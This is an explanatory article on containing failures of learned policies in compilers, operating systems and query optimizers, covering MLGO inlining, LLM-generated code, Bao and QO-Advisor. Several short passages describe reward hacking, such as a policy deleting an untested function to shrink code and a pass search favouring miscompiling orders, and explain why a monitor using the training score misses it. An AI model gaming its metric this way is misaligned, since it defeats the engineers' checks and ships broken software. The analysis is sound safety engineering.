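# Restricting the action space versus checking outputs when machine learning optimizes system software

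## What learned policies decide in system software, and how they can fail

System software is the software that other programs run on. It includes compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor; operating systems, which share out processors, memory and disks; databases; and network stacks, which move data between machines. Faults in system software can spread to other programs; a bug in a compiler, for example, can end up in every program built with it.

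Nearly all system software makes small choices quickly. An operating system picks which waiting task runs next, a database picks the order in which to combine tables, and a network stack picks how fast to send data. Finding the best option would often take more time than it saves, so engineers write heuristics, or rules of thumb, that pick a good option instead. Machine learning can often pick better options than heuristics, but it can also pick badly in ways its designers did not foresee, and engineers have to decide how to contain those failures.

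### One decision: whether to inline a function

Suppose a program contains a small function, square(x), that returns x times x, and another function, the caller, contains the call square(5). The compiler can leave the call alone, so the running program jumps to the code of square and back. Or it can inline the function by copying its body into the caller, so that the call becomes 5 × 5. Inlining avoids the jump and lets the compiler replace the multiplication with its result, 25. Much of the value of inlining comes from such follow-on simplifications.

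Inlining copies a function into the places that call it, so a function with a hundred callers can become a hundred copies. The compiler has to process all of them, and code that outgrows the processor's fast instruction memory may run slower. Each call site (a place where one function calls another) is a yes-or-no choice, so a program with 30 of them allows 2^30 combinations, about a billion. Large programs have many thousands of call sites, and no everyday compiler searches every combination. The choices also interact, because inlining a function makes its caller bigger, which affects whether the caller is itself worth inlining somewhere else.

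LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler toolkit, relies on a score instead. *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the compiler walks through the function's body as if it had already been copied, estimates a cost, discounts code that would simplify away because an argument is a known constant, and compares the total with a threshold. The threshold varies with factors such as how often the call runs, and some functions with a simple structure get a bonus.

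Developers set the weights and thresholds in such scores from experience and by trial and error, according to Wang and O'Boyle's survey *Machine Learning in Compiler Optimisation* (2018). The survey cites studies in which the best inlining threshold varied between programs and a single setting for all of them often performed poorly. Machine learning offers an alternative to developing a good cost function by hand, which can take months or years for one processor design and then has to be repeated for the next.

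### Policy, mechanism and action space

Inlining involves a policy and a mechanism. The policy decides which option to take, and it may be a heuristic, a trained model or generated code. The mechanism is the trusted code that carries out the decision by copying the function body, keeping its variables from clashing with the caller's and connecting up the result. A correct inlining mechanism is semantics-preserving, meaning that the program gives the same results before and after the change. The action space is the set of all decisions or outputs that the learned part can produce. For a model that chooses whether to inline at one call site, the action space consists of "inline" and "do not inline".

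Many learned policies come from reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error. The policy receives a description of the current situation and picks an action, and a scoring rule returns a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The method suits inlining because nobody has a list of correct answers for a model to copy, but a compiler can compile the same program repeatedly with different choices and measure the results.

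The split between policy and mechanism is much older than learned compilers. In the early 1970s, a group at Carnegie Mellon University built Hydra, an operating system kernel (the privileged core that controls the hardware). In *HYDRA*, Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974) listed the separation of mechanism and policy among their design principles and credited Per Brinch Hansen with the argument for it. They thought existing systems were hard to adapt partly because those systems mixed the two. For flexibility, they wanted to leave complex decisions to whoever built on top of the kernel.

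In *Policy/Mechanism Separation in HYDRA*, Levin, Cohen and colleagues (1975) worked out how to separate policy from mechanism in scheduling, paging (moving memory contents to and from disk) and protection. Their kernel consists almost entirely of mechanisms. It makes policy decisions only to settle conflicting requests for hardware, and only as far as fairness requires.

The argument that matters most for machine learning is about safety. Wulf (1981), in *HYDRA Cmmp An Experimental Computer System*, assumes that any user-written program contains bugs and "may even be malevolent". A policy program therefore controls a device by requesting a kernel operation, which validates the request first, and never writes directly to the device's control registers. Scheduling worked similarly. The kernel ran a simple scheduler that favoured high-priority processes and rotated among equals, while a policy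 module outside the kernel set each process's priority and the length of its turn. A bad policy module could make its own processes run very slowly, but it could not overwrite another program's memory, and the kernel had a natural place to stop it from monopolising the processor.

Hydra's designers wanted policy programs to make every decision, but switching into one each time was too slow. Instead, the policy programs set parameters at intervals, and the kernel applied them in between. Running a neural network inside an operating system today raises the same problem.

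The argument changes little if a trained model replaces Hydra's user-written policy. In 2003 Stephenson, Amarasinghe and colleagues did roughly this for compilers in *Meta Optimization*. They used random variation and selection to evolve formulas that ranked the options open to an existing compiler algorithm, such as which variable to move to memory when the processor's registers run short. They thought it might be possible to evolve the algorithm too, but chose not to because evolving only the ranking formulas made the search far smaller and "the underlying algorithm ensures optimization legality". Trofin and colleagues later took the same approach to inlining in LLVM, using a trained model to decide which calls to inline and leaving the code that copies the function bodies unchanged.

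In real code, the policy that decides whether an optimization is worthwhile can also contain checks for whether it is safe. LLVM's usual cost estimate for inlining also rejects some functions that the inlining mechanism cannot safely copy, including certain functions that take a variable number of arguments. If an engineer replaces the whole estimate with a policy that always answers "yes", the compiler crashes on those functions until a separate legality check is added before the new policy. Whether a policy "cannot break anything" therefore depends on where the legality checks are, and someone has to inspect the code to find out.

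### Wrong, slow, or good only on paper

That crash is a correctness failure, in which the system gives a wrong result, crashes or corrupts data. In a performance regression, the result is right but takes more time or resources than under the old policy. An inlining policy that inlines too often causes regressions. The program still computes the right answers, but it is several times larger and takes far longer to compile.

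Restricting the action space is much less effective against performance regressions than against wrong results. Stephenson and colleagues point out that even small changes to a ranking formula can drastically improve or reduce performance. This is true even though every option the formula ranks is legal. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a harsher case from networking, in which a learned congestion controller (the component that sets how fast a machine sends data) can suddenly use much less of the available bandwidth and fail to recover. A controller in that state may still be sending valid packets, but very few of them.

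Correctness failures and performance regressions need different safeguards because engineers detect and undo them differently. Correctness has a fixed standard, which is that the inlined program must behave like the original on any machine. Even one violation may be unacceptable, since going back to the old policy does not restore a corrupted file. A correctness safeguard therefore has to act before anyone relies on the output.

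Speed depends on the hardware, the workload and whatever else is running, and a regression is defined only relative to the old policy. A proof that two programs compute the same results does not show which one is faster, so someone has to measure. A system can usually tolerate a slow choice long enough for someone to measure it and switch back. But in software that has to meet a deadline, such as the controller of an industrial machine, a late answer counts as a wrong one, so the two kinds of failure overlap.

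Reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used for training or selection without doing the intended task, can also get past both kinds of safeguard. Suppose the measure is the size of the finished program, and a learned policy may edit the code freely. The policy can score very well by deleting a rarely used function, and the tests will still pass if none of them calls that function.

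An inlining policy that can only choose whether to inline a call cannot delete a function that the program still needs, but it can still reduce code size at the expense of speed if the training score omits speed. Saxena and colleagues describe the underlying problem in operating systems: a training objective can hardly encode every bad state the system might reach. A monitor that uses the same score as the training procedure will miss this kind of failure. Engineers need an independent measurement or an action space too narrow to allow the shortcut.

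### Why kernel developers hesitate

Saxena and colleagues give four reasons why operating system practitioners are reluctant to put learned policies in the kernel, and misbehaviour of these kinds is only one of them. They base the list on their own experience and on conversations with other researchers and people in industry, not on a survey. On misbehaviour, they add that a model may do badly on particular inputs even when its training objective is sound, and that an update to the kernel or its drivers can make the training data stale. A policy that was safe when it shipped may therefore become unsafe after such an update.

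Their next reason is opacity. Developers often cannot tell why a neural network made a given choice, and they may be unable to reproduce it because the exact combination of inputs on a busy machine will not recur. Opacity is also a security problem, because a hostile application could feed the model inputs that lead it to slow down everyone else's work.

The remaining reasons are overhead and the difficulty of collecting data and training in the kernel. Running the model takes time while the system waits for an answer, its weights take up memory, and developers have lacked a way to judge whether the gain justifies the overhead. Gathering varied enough inputs for a model requires measuring complicated, critical code throughout the kernel, and learning by trial and error is hard to arrange where errors can crash the machine. The guardrail framework that Saxena and colleagues propose addresses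 misbehaviour, opacity and overhead, but not data collection or training.

Heuristics fail too, so it would be unfair to compare learned policies with perfect ones. The same paper notes that, after decades of refinement, an operating system may still spend up to 500 milliseconds allocating one large block of memory, or leave processor cores idle while tasks are waiting. Saxena and colleagues accept that learned policies still face a stricter standard, as driverless cars do. Some of that strictness seems reasonable, because when a heuristic fails, a developer can at least read it.

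Linux adds an obstacle because its kernel code cannot directly use floating-point arithmetic, the arithmetic of fractional numbers on which most models depend. *Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel* (Dubeyko, 2026) proposes running the model outside the kernel as an ordinary program that makes recommendations, with an emergency mode in which the kernel works without them. This arrangement resembles Hydra's. Replying to the proposal on the Linux mailing list in February, the kernel developer Corbet (2026) asked for documentation and, perhaps more important, for "a real user for this facility". Dubeyko has built a proof of concept and lists uses in file systems and memory monitoring as future work.

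### Where the safeguards sit

Engineers can intervene before the learned policy decides, after it decides but before the system uses its output, or while the system is using that output.

Restricting the action space limits a model's options before it chooses. If the model can only output "inline" or "do not inline", and the legality checks and the code that copies the function body are correct, then neither output can change what the program computes, so nobody has to check the outputs for correctness. The restriction also rules out any optimization that isn't among the options. A model limited to those two outputs can't replace the program's algorithm, even if a different one would run ten times faster.

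If a model may instead rewrite the whole function, a checker has to accept or reject the new version before it reaches users. The checker can be a proof tool, a test suite, a trial run, a simulator or a reviewer. A proof tool tries to show that the new function matches the old one on every input. A test suite compares them on some inputs, and a trial run measures how long the new one takes on a particular machine. These checks provide very different levels of assurance, and all of them take time before anyone benefits from the rewrite.

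During use, the safeguard is a runtime monitor, code that watches a learned policy and acts when the policy violates a stated property. Often it switches to a fallback, the older, trusted policy. Monitoring doesn't fit inlining well, because the compiler has finished its work by the time the program runs. The nearest equivalent is to notice that a new release is slow and rebuild it with the old heuristic. Monitoring suits schedulers and congestion controllers better, because they make decisions repeatedly and can change course at the next one. A monitor that checks only results must detect some bad behaviour before it can react.

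Restricting a learned policy's actions relies on the underlying mechanism to handle every allowed decision safely, including ones that no sensible engineer would make. Checking its outputs relies on a checker that can recognize bad outputs even when they look nothing like the ones its designers had in mind. The better choice depends on whether the mechanism or the checker is easier to build. Compilers already contain inlining code that has had years of use, so restricting a policy to inlining decisions takes little extra work. A coding agent, meaning a language model that writes code, runs it and acts on the results over many steps, has no ready-made list of safe options to choose from. Engineers can also combine the two approaches. In Hydra, policy modules set a scheduler's parameters, and the kernel still validated a request before it touched a device.

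## Learned choices inside a trusted compiler

MLGO, the Google framework that put a trained inlining policy into LLVM, closely follows the split between policy and mechanism. Trofin and colleagues state the rule as "we replace heuristics, not semantics-preserving code". They started with inlining to make programs smaller, because size is easy to measure and, unlike speed, does not vary between runs.

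### One call site at a time

LLVM works through the call graph, a map of which functions call which, from the bottom up. At each call site, the compiler first settles the cases that leave no choice, without consulting the model, by following any inlining instruction from the programmer and running its legality checks. A policy that always chooses to inline therefore can't cause the crashes that occur when someone replaces the legality checks along with the heuristic.

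If a choice remains, the compiler computes 11 numbers. Three count the caller's basic blocks (stretches of code with no branches inside them), the blocks among these that run only under some condition, and the places that use the caller. Three more give the same counts for the function being called. Another three are the call's height in the call graph, its number of constant arguments, and the cost estimate that LLVM already computed for its old heuristic. The last two count the functions and the calls in the module, the unit of code that the compiler is processing.

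A small neural network takes these 11 numbers as its only input and outputs 1 (inline) or 0 (do not inline). The inliner acts on the output and moves to the next call site, where the numbers reflect any changes made to the program so far. The numbers leave out nearly everything about the program, which limits how good the network's decisions can be but doesn't affect whether they are legal.

### Training for size

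In principle, each inlining decision has its own reward. The reward for not inlining a call is zero. The reward for inlining it is the caller's size before the change minus its size afterwards, plus the size of the called function if the compiler can now delete it because nothing else calls it. Suppose inlining a 30-byte function makes its caller grow from 100 bytes to 120. The reward is −20 if other calls to the function remain and +10 if none do.

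These sizes aren't available during inlining, because the compiler generates machine code later. Trofin and colleagues therefore compile the whole module, measure the result, and credit the entire sequence of decisions with the total saving. This signal is cruder, so training needs more data and may produce a worse policy. To save time, they first train the network to imitate LLVM's existing heuristic, then train it further to improve on that.

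The two training methods, tried on an internal search application of more than 28,000 modules, were policy gradient and evolution strategies. Policy gradient is a standard form of reinforcement learning. Evolution strategies try many randomly altered copies of the model's weights and move towards the ones that did well. The baseline was -Oz, the LLVM setting that aims for the smallest code.

| Training method | Hidden layers | Code size reduction against -Oz | Parallel data collectors | Training time |
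|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 2 | 4.95% | 100 | about 12 hours |
| Evolution strategies | 2 | 3.74% | 488 | about 60 hours |
| Evolution strategies | 4 | 5.94% | 488 | about 150 hours |

These reductions are for the application that supplied the training data. The policies also shrank three other internal applications and Clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler, which is better evidence that they generalize. Four months later, after active development of both the software and the compiler, the savings had fallen somewhat but not disappeared.

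Engineers finish training the network before the compiler ships. They freeze the weights, translate the network into ordinary machine code and build it into the compiler, which goes through its usual release process. Trofin and colleagues ruled out learning during use because the same source code could then compile differently from one day to the next, and build systems save time by relying on identical output for identical input. On one large module, the frozen model made inlining 10% slower, which made the whole compilation about 1% longer because inlining takes 10–15% of compile time.

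The engineers gave up the ability to read the policy. When it makes a bad choice in the field, they can add the case to the training data or look for a missing input. If a release can't wait, they can return to an earlier model or use the old heuristic for the affected module.

### The guarantee as an induction

If every allowed action preserves the program's meaning at every call site, we can be sure that the network won't change what the program computes, even if we don't understand how the network works. The proof is by induction. Let P₀ be the program before inlining and Pₖ the program after k decisions. P₀ has the same meaning as itself. If Pₖ has the same meaning as P₀, then so does Pₖ₊₁, because the next action preserves meaning. The program therefore has the same meaning as P₀ after any number of decisions.

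This argument does not depend on the policy. The program would still give the right answers if a coin toss, a network with corrupted weights or an attacker made the choices. For a program with 30 undecided call sites, the induction covers all of the billion or so combinations at once, while an output checker must check each new output.

The argument has three premises. The mechanism must be correct on every program it might receive, including unusual ones produced by earlier decisions. Something other than the model must rule out illegal actions. The input program must have a well-defined meaning to preserve.

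The induction also applies to models whose outputs are not yes-or-no answers, as long as trusted code carries out each choice. *The Next 700 ML-Enabled Compiler Optimizations* (VenkataKeerthy, Gorantla and colleagues, 2023) compares what various learned optimizers may output. LLVM's other built-in model helps with register allocation, which decides what to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots. The model outputs an index that tells the compiler which slot to free. Other models output a sequence of compiler passes. A pass is a piece of the compiler that rewrites the program in one way, for instance by removing instructions whose results are never used.

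### Naming the passes or writing the code

A language model can list passes too, but it can also write the optimized program directly, and then the induction no longer applies. In *Large Language Models for Compiler Optimization*, Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2023) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to do both, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The model read a function in LLVM's intermediate representation, the internal language on which most of the compiler's passes work, and produced a list of passes, a prediction of the instruction counts and the optimized code.

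The compiler runs only the list of passes from the model's output, and the rest of the output is used only in training. Over 100,000 test functions, the model's lists produced 3.01% fewer instructions than -Oz. The model recommended -Oz itself for about 94% of the functions, so the whole gain came from the remainder. The lists improved 4,136 functions and made 526 worse. Engineers can avoid that loss by also compiling with -Oz and keeping the smaller result. A largely random search over pass lists saved 5.03%, but it needed 2.5 billion extra compilations.

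The training exercise shows what would happen if the compiler used the model's own code. On a validation set of 1,000 functions, 90.5% of the code compiled, and 70% matched the compiler's output character for character. On the 100,000 test functions, the figures were 90.3% and 68.4%. So for 21.9% of the test functions, the model wrote code that compiled but differed from the compiler's.

A mismatch can be harmless. Two versions of a function can behave identically even if they use different variable names, or if one computes a + b where the other computes b + a. Checking whether they do requires running both versions or proving them equivalent. Cummins and colleagues couldn't run all of them because many of the test functions came without input data or a program to call them. The share of silently wrong code is therefore known only to be above zero, as their examples show, and at most 21.9%.

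The paper's error analysis separates mistakes that the compiler catches from those it misses. Of the 9,744 outputs that failed to compile, 5,777 contained type errors, such as defining a value as an integer and later using it as a true-or-false value. In one case the model dropped a single character while copying a 493-character string. The compiler rejects such code, so these mistakes only waste an attempt. The model also wrote incorrect code that compiled. When asked to optimize a function that returns the lowest 8 bits of a large constant, it correctly identified that the answer could be computed in advance but got the arithmetic wrong, so the compiled function would have returned the wrong number.

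These results come from a 2023 model, and later models do much more. *Meta Large Language Model Compiler* (Cummins, Seeker and colleagues, 2024) released a 13-billion-parameter model that reduced binary size by 4.88% by choosing passes. At an earlier stage of training, when the model had learned to imitate the compiler but not yet to choose passes, 95.6% of the code it wrote compiled, though only 20% matched the compiler's output exactly. It had to reproduce the effect of random lists of up to 50 passes, which is harder than mostly reproducing -Oz, so the lower match rate doesn't mean the model was worse. Later training on choosing passes and one other task lowered the share that compiled to 61.4% and the share that matched to 5.4%.

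By 2026 a much smaller model could write useful optimized code most of the time. *LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with feedback from Alive2, a tool that tries to prove that two pieces of LLVM code are equivalent. On 4,386 test functions, Alive2 proved 89.9% of the model's outputs correct. By LLVM's estimates of instruction time, the code ran 2.30 times as fast as unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 times for instcombine, the hand-written LLVM pass that the model was imitating. The model beat instcombine on a fifth of the functions. But 5.4% of its outputs compiled and changed what the function did. That rate would be too high for a compiler, and the system is usable only because it keeps the original code whenever the proof fails.

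Fang and colleagues also describe a model by Wei and colleagues that writes assembly code, the readable form of processor instructions. Its output passed the tests in 96% of cases and ran on average 1.47 times as fast as code compiled with GCC's -O3 setting. But accuracy fell to zero when the prompt didn't include GCC's optimized code.

### Correct but enormous

The induction doesn't limit how large the program becomes. Suppose each function in a chain calls the next one twice, and a policy inlines every call. The number of copies doubles at each level, so there are more than a million copies of a function twenty levels down. Every step is legal and the resulting program would still give the right answer, but the compiler may never finish producing it.

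MLGO therefore sets a hard limit on how much the number of instructions in a compilation unit may grow. Trofin and colleagues added it in case the policy misbehaves in circumstances they had not foreseen. The limit is another restriction on the action space, because once growth reaches it, the policy can no longer choose to inline. This prevents a runaway compilation, but the policy can still make many poor decisions before reaching the limit.

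Policies that choose passes can also do badly. In *CompilerGym*, Cummins, Wasti and colleagues (2021) built a training environment in which a policy picks from 124 LLVM passes, in any order and with no limit on how many it applies. They trained four reinforcement learning algorithms on randomly generated programs and tested them on other kinds of code. Only one algorithm matched or beat -Oz on any of the 13 other collections of programs, and it did so on two. On a collection of stress tests for LLVM, the same algorithm left about ten times as many instructions as -Oz did.

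### When the mechanism has bugs

An unusual order of passes can also produce wrong results, because compilers have bugs and their developers mostly test the usual orders. To catch such errors, the *CompilerGym* environment includes a check that replays a sequence of passes to see whether the output is the same each time. For programs that can run, it also compares the behaviour of differently compiled versions and uses LLVM's own detectors for memory errors and similar faults. The replays showed that the gvn-sink pass could give different output for the same input, because it sorted blocks of code by their memory addresses, which change between runs. The researchers removed the pass from the action space.

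In their 2024 work on Meta's model, Cummins and colleagues warn that running passes in untested orders "may expose subtle correctness errors". They searched for the passes that made each program smallest, which produced 1,704,443 different lists of passes. They then applied each list to 164 small programs that come with their own tests. For 167,971 of the lists, or 9.85%, the compiler crashed or a compiled program failed.

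That figure probably doesn't describe pass orders in general. The search kept whichever list gave the smallest file, and a bug that wrongly deletes code makes a file smaller, so the search may have favoured faulty lists. If so, this was reward hacking, even though the search could only choose among supposedly safe actions. On the other hand, 164 small programs can't trigger every bug, so some of the lists that passed may also be faulty.

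The researchers had also left out passes that don't preserve a program's meaning. One of them, internalize, hides a module's functions from other modules, which is safe only if nothing outside needs them. Even with the action space restricted in this way, they tested every list of passes that the model proposed and used -Oz if the list failed.

MLGO is less exposed because it doesn't change the order of passes, but inlining can still trigger bugs in later passes. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) describes a small program that should return 0 but returns 143 when LLVM optimizes it. The inlining is legal, but instcombine then wrongly simplifies the code that inlining exposed. A policy that didn't inline the call might have avoided the bug.

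Such bugs are not rare. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes spending more than $10,000 in one afternoon on AI agents that read LLVM's source code and reported hundreds of plausible bugs. Lebar had examined only about 30 of the reports, and some of the agents' judgements were wrong. In one of those 30, LLVM splits an indivisible write to memory into two writes, which Lebar expects to be harmless 99% of the time and to corrupt data the rest.

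The old heuristic relies on the same faulty mechanism, so the guarantee is best read as relative to that heuristic. A learned inlining policy adds no new way to miscompile a program, but it may trigger existing bugs that the heuristic happened to avoid.

### Programs without a fixed meaning

Languages such as C leave some operations undefined, including reading an uninitialized variable and overflowing a signed integer. A compiler may assume that a program never does these things. Suppose a function reads a variable that its caller forgot to set. While the two functions stay separate, the read may find a zero in memory every time, and the program seems to work for years. After inlining, the compiler can detect that nothing sets the variable and may substitute any value. The bug is the programmer's, but users will notice only that the program broke when the compiler got a new policy.

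Undefined behaviour can make it hard to say whether an optimization is wrong. Cummins and colleagues report that their 2023 model wrongly deleted a loop from a function. The loop counts upwards until the square of the counter reaches a given limit. They call the deletion unsafe because the loop never ends if the limit has its largest possible value. But in that case the square overflows once the counter reaches 46,341, and C leaves signed overflow undefined. A compiler may assume that the overflow never happens, so the deletion is arguably legal.

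LLVM's developers have had the same difficulty with their own intermediate representation. *Alive2 Part 2*, a post about looking for miscompilations with LLVM's unit tests, reports that some bugs could not be fixed right away because the community had not agreed on what the code should mean. A claim that a transformation preserves meaning can only be as precise as the agreed definition of that meaning.

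### Where learned inlining runs now

Learned inlining has been part of LLVM since version 11, and the register allocation model since version 14, according to VenkataKeerthy and colleagues. LLVM's *Machine Learning* documentation lists those two as the heuristics with learned replacements. Anyone can build the compiler with them, but the known large deployments are Google's. *LLVM MLGO*, a set of slides by Trofin, dates learned inlining in Fuchsia, an operating system for Google's home devices, to about 2020. Chrome on Android and a cloud system with a fixed-size boot partition followed in 2022. A Google slide deck that LLVM (2025) published in October lists Chrome on mobile, Fuchsia and the Google Search app for Android as current users.

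*Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM* (Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues, 2022) reports size savings of up to 20% from learned inlining, compared with a maximum of 7% in the original MLGO paper, and up to 1.5% more queries per second from learned register allocation.

Inlining for speed has proved harder. In 2021, Trofin and colleagues planned to try it next, using estimates of memory use and instruction counts instead of slow and noisy timing runs. The 2025 slides still describe neural networks as difficult to use for this purpose, because the performance of data-centre software is hard to model well enough to provide a reward. Google's Magellan project instead has a language model write the heuristic as code. A policy trained for size can also make software slower. In an experiment with Chromium's build settings, developers turned off the learned inliner for high-end builds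 and gained about 2% on Speedometer 2.0, a browser responsiveness test.

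## Trial runs before a learned database plan is used

Speed is as hard to measure for learned database policies as for learned inlining. A database query states which data the user wants but not how to find it. The database's query optimizer works that out by choosing a query plan, which sets the order for combining the tables, the algorithm for each combination and the way to read each table.

### One answer, many running times

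*Are LLM agents good at join order optimization?*, by Liang, Marcus and colleagues, uses the example of counting the films that Sony produced and Scarlett Johansson starred in. The database can list Johansson's films and keep the ones by Sony, list Sony's films and keep the ones with Johansson, or make both lists and find the overlap. All three plans give the same count. The first is probably the fastest if Johansson has made far fewer films than Sony, but the optimizer can't be sure of that without doing much of the work of answering the query.

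A join combines two tables on matching values. The result of several joins doesn't depend on their order, much as a sum doesn't depend on the order of the numbers. An optimizer gets from one plan to another by applying semantics-preserving rules. Microsoft's database, SQL Server, has more than 325 of these rules, according to *Leveraging Query Optimizers to Verify Soundness of LLM-Based Query Rewrites* (Narasayya and Chaudhuri, 2026). As with learned inlining, every plan the optimizer can reach therefore gives the right answer if the rules have no bugs, apart from details that the query leaves open, such as the order of the rows.

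Even a small query has many possible plans. Five tables can be joined in 1,680 orders, counting which table goes first in each join. With three algorithms available for each of the four joins, there are 136,080 plans. Liang and colleagues note that analytics queries regularly join 20 to 30 tables.

The algorithms also differ enormously in speed. A loop join takes each row of one table and searches the other table for matches. If both tables have 100,000 rows and there is no index, that takes 10 billion comparisons. A hash join builds a lookup table from one side and reads through the other once, which takes roughly 200,000 steps. But if the first table contributes a single row and the second has an index, the loop join needs only one lookup, while the hash join still reads the whole second table.

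Optimizers choose between plans by estimating how many rows each step will produce, and these estimates are often bad. If 10% of the cars in a table are Hondas and 1% are Accords, an optimizer that treats the two conditions as independent expects 0.1% of the cars to be Honda Accords. The true figure is 1%, because every Accord is a Honda. Such errors multiply as a query adds conditions and joins. In *Still Asking*, Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2025) look back on their tests of several databases with 113 queries about films. Estimates for the larger joins were routinely wrong by a factor of ten or more. In PostgreSQL, a popular open-source database, these errors kept about 10% of the queries from finishing in a reasonable time.

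Turning off loop joins for every query doesn't work either. PostgreSQL tends to choose them too often because it underestimates row counts, but Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2020) found in *Bao* that turning them off made one of the same film queries three times as fast and made another take almost 50 times as long. A policy that could only switch loop joins on or off could never cause a wrong answer, but it could still turn a one-minute query into one that takes most of an hour.

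### From whole plans to single rules

*Neo* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2019), the first attempt to learn an entire optimizer, gave its model nearly all of these choices. It trained a neural network to predict how long a complete or partial plan would take. Neo starts with no joins decided and keeps extending the most promising partial plan until it has a join order, an algorithm for each join and a way to read each table. The database engine then adds any sorting or hashing steps the plan needs, which ensures that the result is correct.

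Neo first learned from plans that PostgreSQL's own optimizer had produced, then from the running times of its own plans. After training, it matched or beat commercial optimizers on their own engines. But it had to run each of its plans to learn from it, and the worst plans took the longest to run. Neo needed about 24 hours of training and couldn't adapt to changes in the data or the table structure. According to the Bao paper, learned optimizers of this kind could also choose plans that ran 100 times slower than a traditional optimizer's on some queries, even while beating it on average.

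Bao keeps the traditional optimizer and chooses among 48 combinations of its settings, such as "no loop joins" or "no index scans". The optimizer produces a plan under each combination, a neural network predicts each plan's running time, and the database runs one of the plans. This is a contextual bandit problem, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the model picks one option based on the situation and learns the reward for that option only. Bao mostly picks the plan with the shortest predicted time but sometimes tries others, in case the prediction is wrong.

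Marcus and colleagues tried letting Bao combine pieces of plans from different settings. For a query on ten tables, this raised the number of choices from 48 to about 49,000, and the model never converged on a good policy. With 48 choices, Bao caught up with PostgreSQL within an hour. On one cloud machine, it cut the time for 5,000 queries from over six hours to just over three. Against a commercial database, it reduced the time by only about 20%.

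Bao has no separate trial run, so it finds out that a plan is slow by running it on a user's query. Marcus and colleagues tested this by adding a 49th combination whose plans were 100 times slower than the best ones. Bao picked it once and then avoided it for the rest of a two-hour experiment. One slow query is a minor problem on a single database but a much bigger one for a service that runs hundreds of thousands of jobs a day.

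SCOPE, Microsoft's internal system for processing very large datasets, is such a service. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes QO-Advisor, which adapts Bao's idea to SCOPE. SCOPE's optimizer has 256 rules. Some must stay on, but in principle a policy could choose any combination of the others. For each job, QO-Advisor may turn one rule on or off, or change nothing, and it considers only the rules that can affect that job's plan, about ten on average. A typical job therefore has 11 options, compared with 1,024 if the model could set all ten rules freely.

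With fewer options, the model needs less data to learn which ones are good. When a job slows down, engineers know which rule to examine and can undo the change by restoring that rule. An earlier version changed many rules at once and was almost impossible to debug. Zhang and colleagues say the simpler design helped them win the product team's trust.

This narrowing wasn't needed for correctness, since even Neo's plans gave the right answers. It made learning less demanding and failures easier to handle, but gave up some possible speed. For example, QO-Advisor can't find an improvement that requires changing two rules together. *HERO* (2024), which presents a rival system, makes this criticism, and Zhang and colleagues list the limit among those they hope to remove.

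### What a cost estimate can and can't filter out

More than 60% of SCOPE jobs recur, running the same script on new data, so QO-Advisor can look for a better plan offline and use it the next time the job runs. Once a day, its pipeline collects records of past jobs, and a contextual bandit recommends at most one rule change for each job.

The bandit's reward is the improvement in the optimizer's cost estimate, because running every candidate would take too many resources. The pipeline then recompiles the job with the recommended change to get the new estimate and find changes that prevent the job from compiling. On one day's jobs, 34.5% of the recommended changes lowered the estimated cost, compared with 10.6% of random ones. Another 13.9% of the recommended changes prevented the job from compiling. The pipeline drops every change that doesn't lower the estimate.

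A lower estimated cost was a poor predictor of actual speed. Zhang and colleagues ran 950 jobs with and without changes that had lowered the estimated cost. Among the jobs with large estimated gains, over 40% ran slower with the changes. One likely reason is that a search for low estimates also finds plans whose costs the optimizer has badly underestimated.

The estimates are still good enough to rule out extremely slow plans. When the team stopped using them and changed rules at random, some plans were orders of magnitude slower, and the trial runs, which normally took half a day, hadn't finished after three days.

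### Why measured gains disappear

QO-Advisor tests the remaining changes in trial runs. It picks one job at random from each recurring script and runs it in a pre-production environment with both the new setting and the default. Each trial is limited to 24 hours, and the trials together have a fixed budget of machines and time.

A gain measured in a trial run may not recur. Zhang and colleagues took changes that had saved time or computing resources in a trial and applied them to the same recurring jobs a week later. More than 40% of the jobs did worse than under the default. To find out why, they ran each job ten times with identical default settings. Running times varied by more than 5% for over 90% of the jobs, and by over 100% for a few. Jobs in a large cluster share machines, so a job's speed depends partly on what else is running.

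Noise is most harmful when someone picks the best of several results. Suppose an engineer tries ten changes to a job, none of which has any effect, and each measured saving has a random error with a standard deviation of 10%. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best change will appear to save about 15%. There is an 82% chance that at least one change will appear to save more than 10%. If the engineer runs the best change again, its expected saving is zero, and half the time it will look slower than the default.

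QO-Advisor's predecessor recompiled each job with 1,000 random combinations of rules, ran the ten most promising and kept the fastest.

Trying more changes makes the problem worse, since the best of 100 useless changes would appear to save about 25%. Measuring each change four times halves the error and reduces the apparent saving from the best of ten to about 8%, but it takes 40 measurements instead of ten. Measuring only the winner again and ignoring its first result takes fewer measurements, and it avoids the selection bias because the new measurement played no part in choosing the winner.

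Another remedy is to discount the measurement. Suppose true gains also vary from change to change, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5%. The best estimate of the true gain is then the measured gain times 5² / (5² + 10²), or one fifth. A measured gain of 15% suggests a true gain of about 3%.

### The validation model

Repeating every trial is impractical for QO-Advisor, so it relies on measurements that are less noisy than running time. The amount of data a job reads and writes depends on its plan and input, and hardly at all on how busy the cluster is. If a new plan reads much less data in a trial, the saving is likely to recur in later runs.

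Zhang and colleagues ran a random sample of jobs over 14 days and fitted a linear regression that predicts the change in compute time from the changes in data read and written. Compute time is processor time plus input and output time, added up over all the parts of a job, and it varies less than the time a user waits. A rule change passes validation only if the model predicts that it will reduce compute time by at least 10%, a margin that allows for some error.

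In a test on 150 jobs from a later day, 91% of the jobs that met this threshold used less compute time, and 85% saved more than 10%. The pipeline writes the accepted changes to a file that pairs each recurring script with one rule change, and SCOPE's optimizer applies the change when the script next runs.

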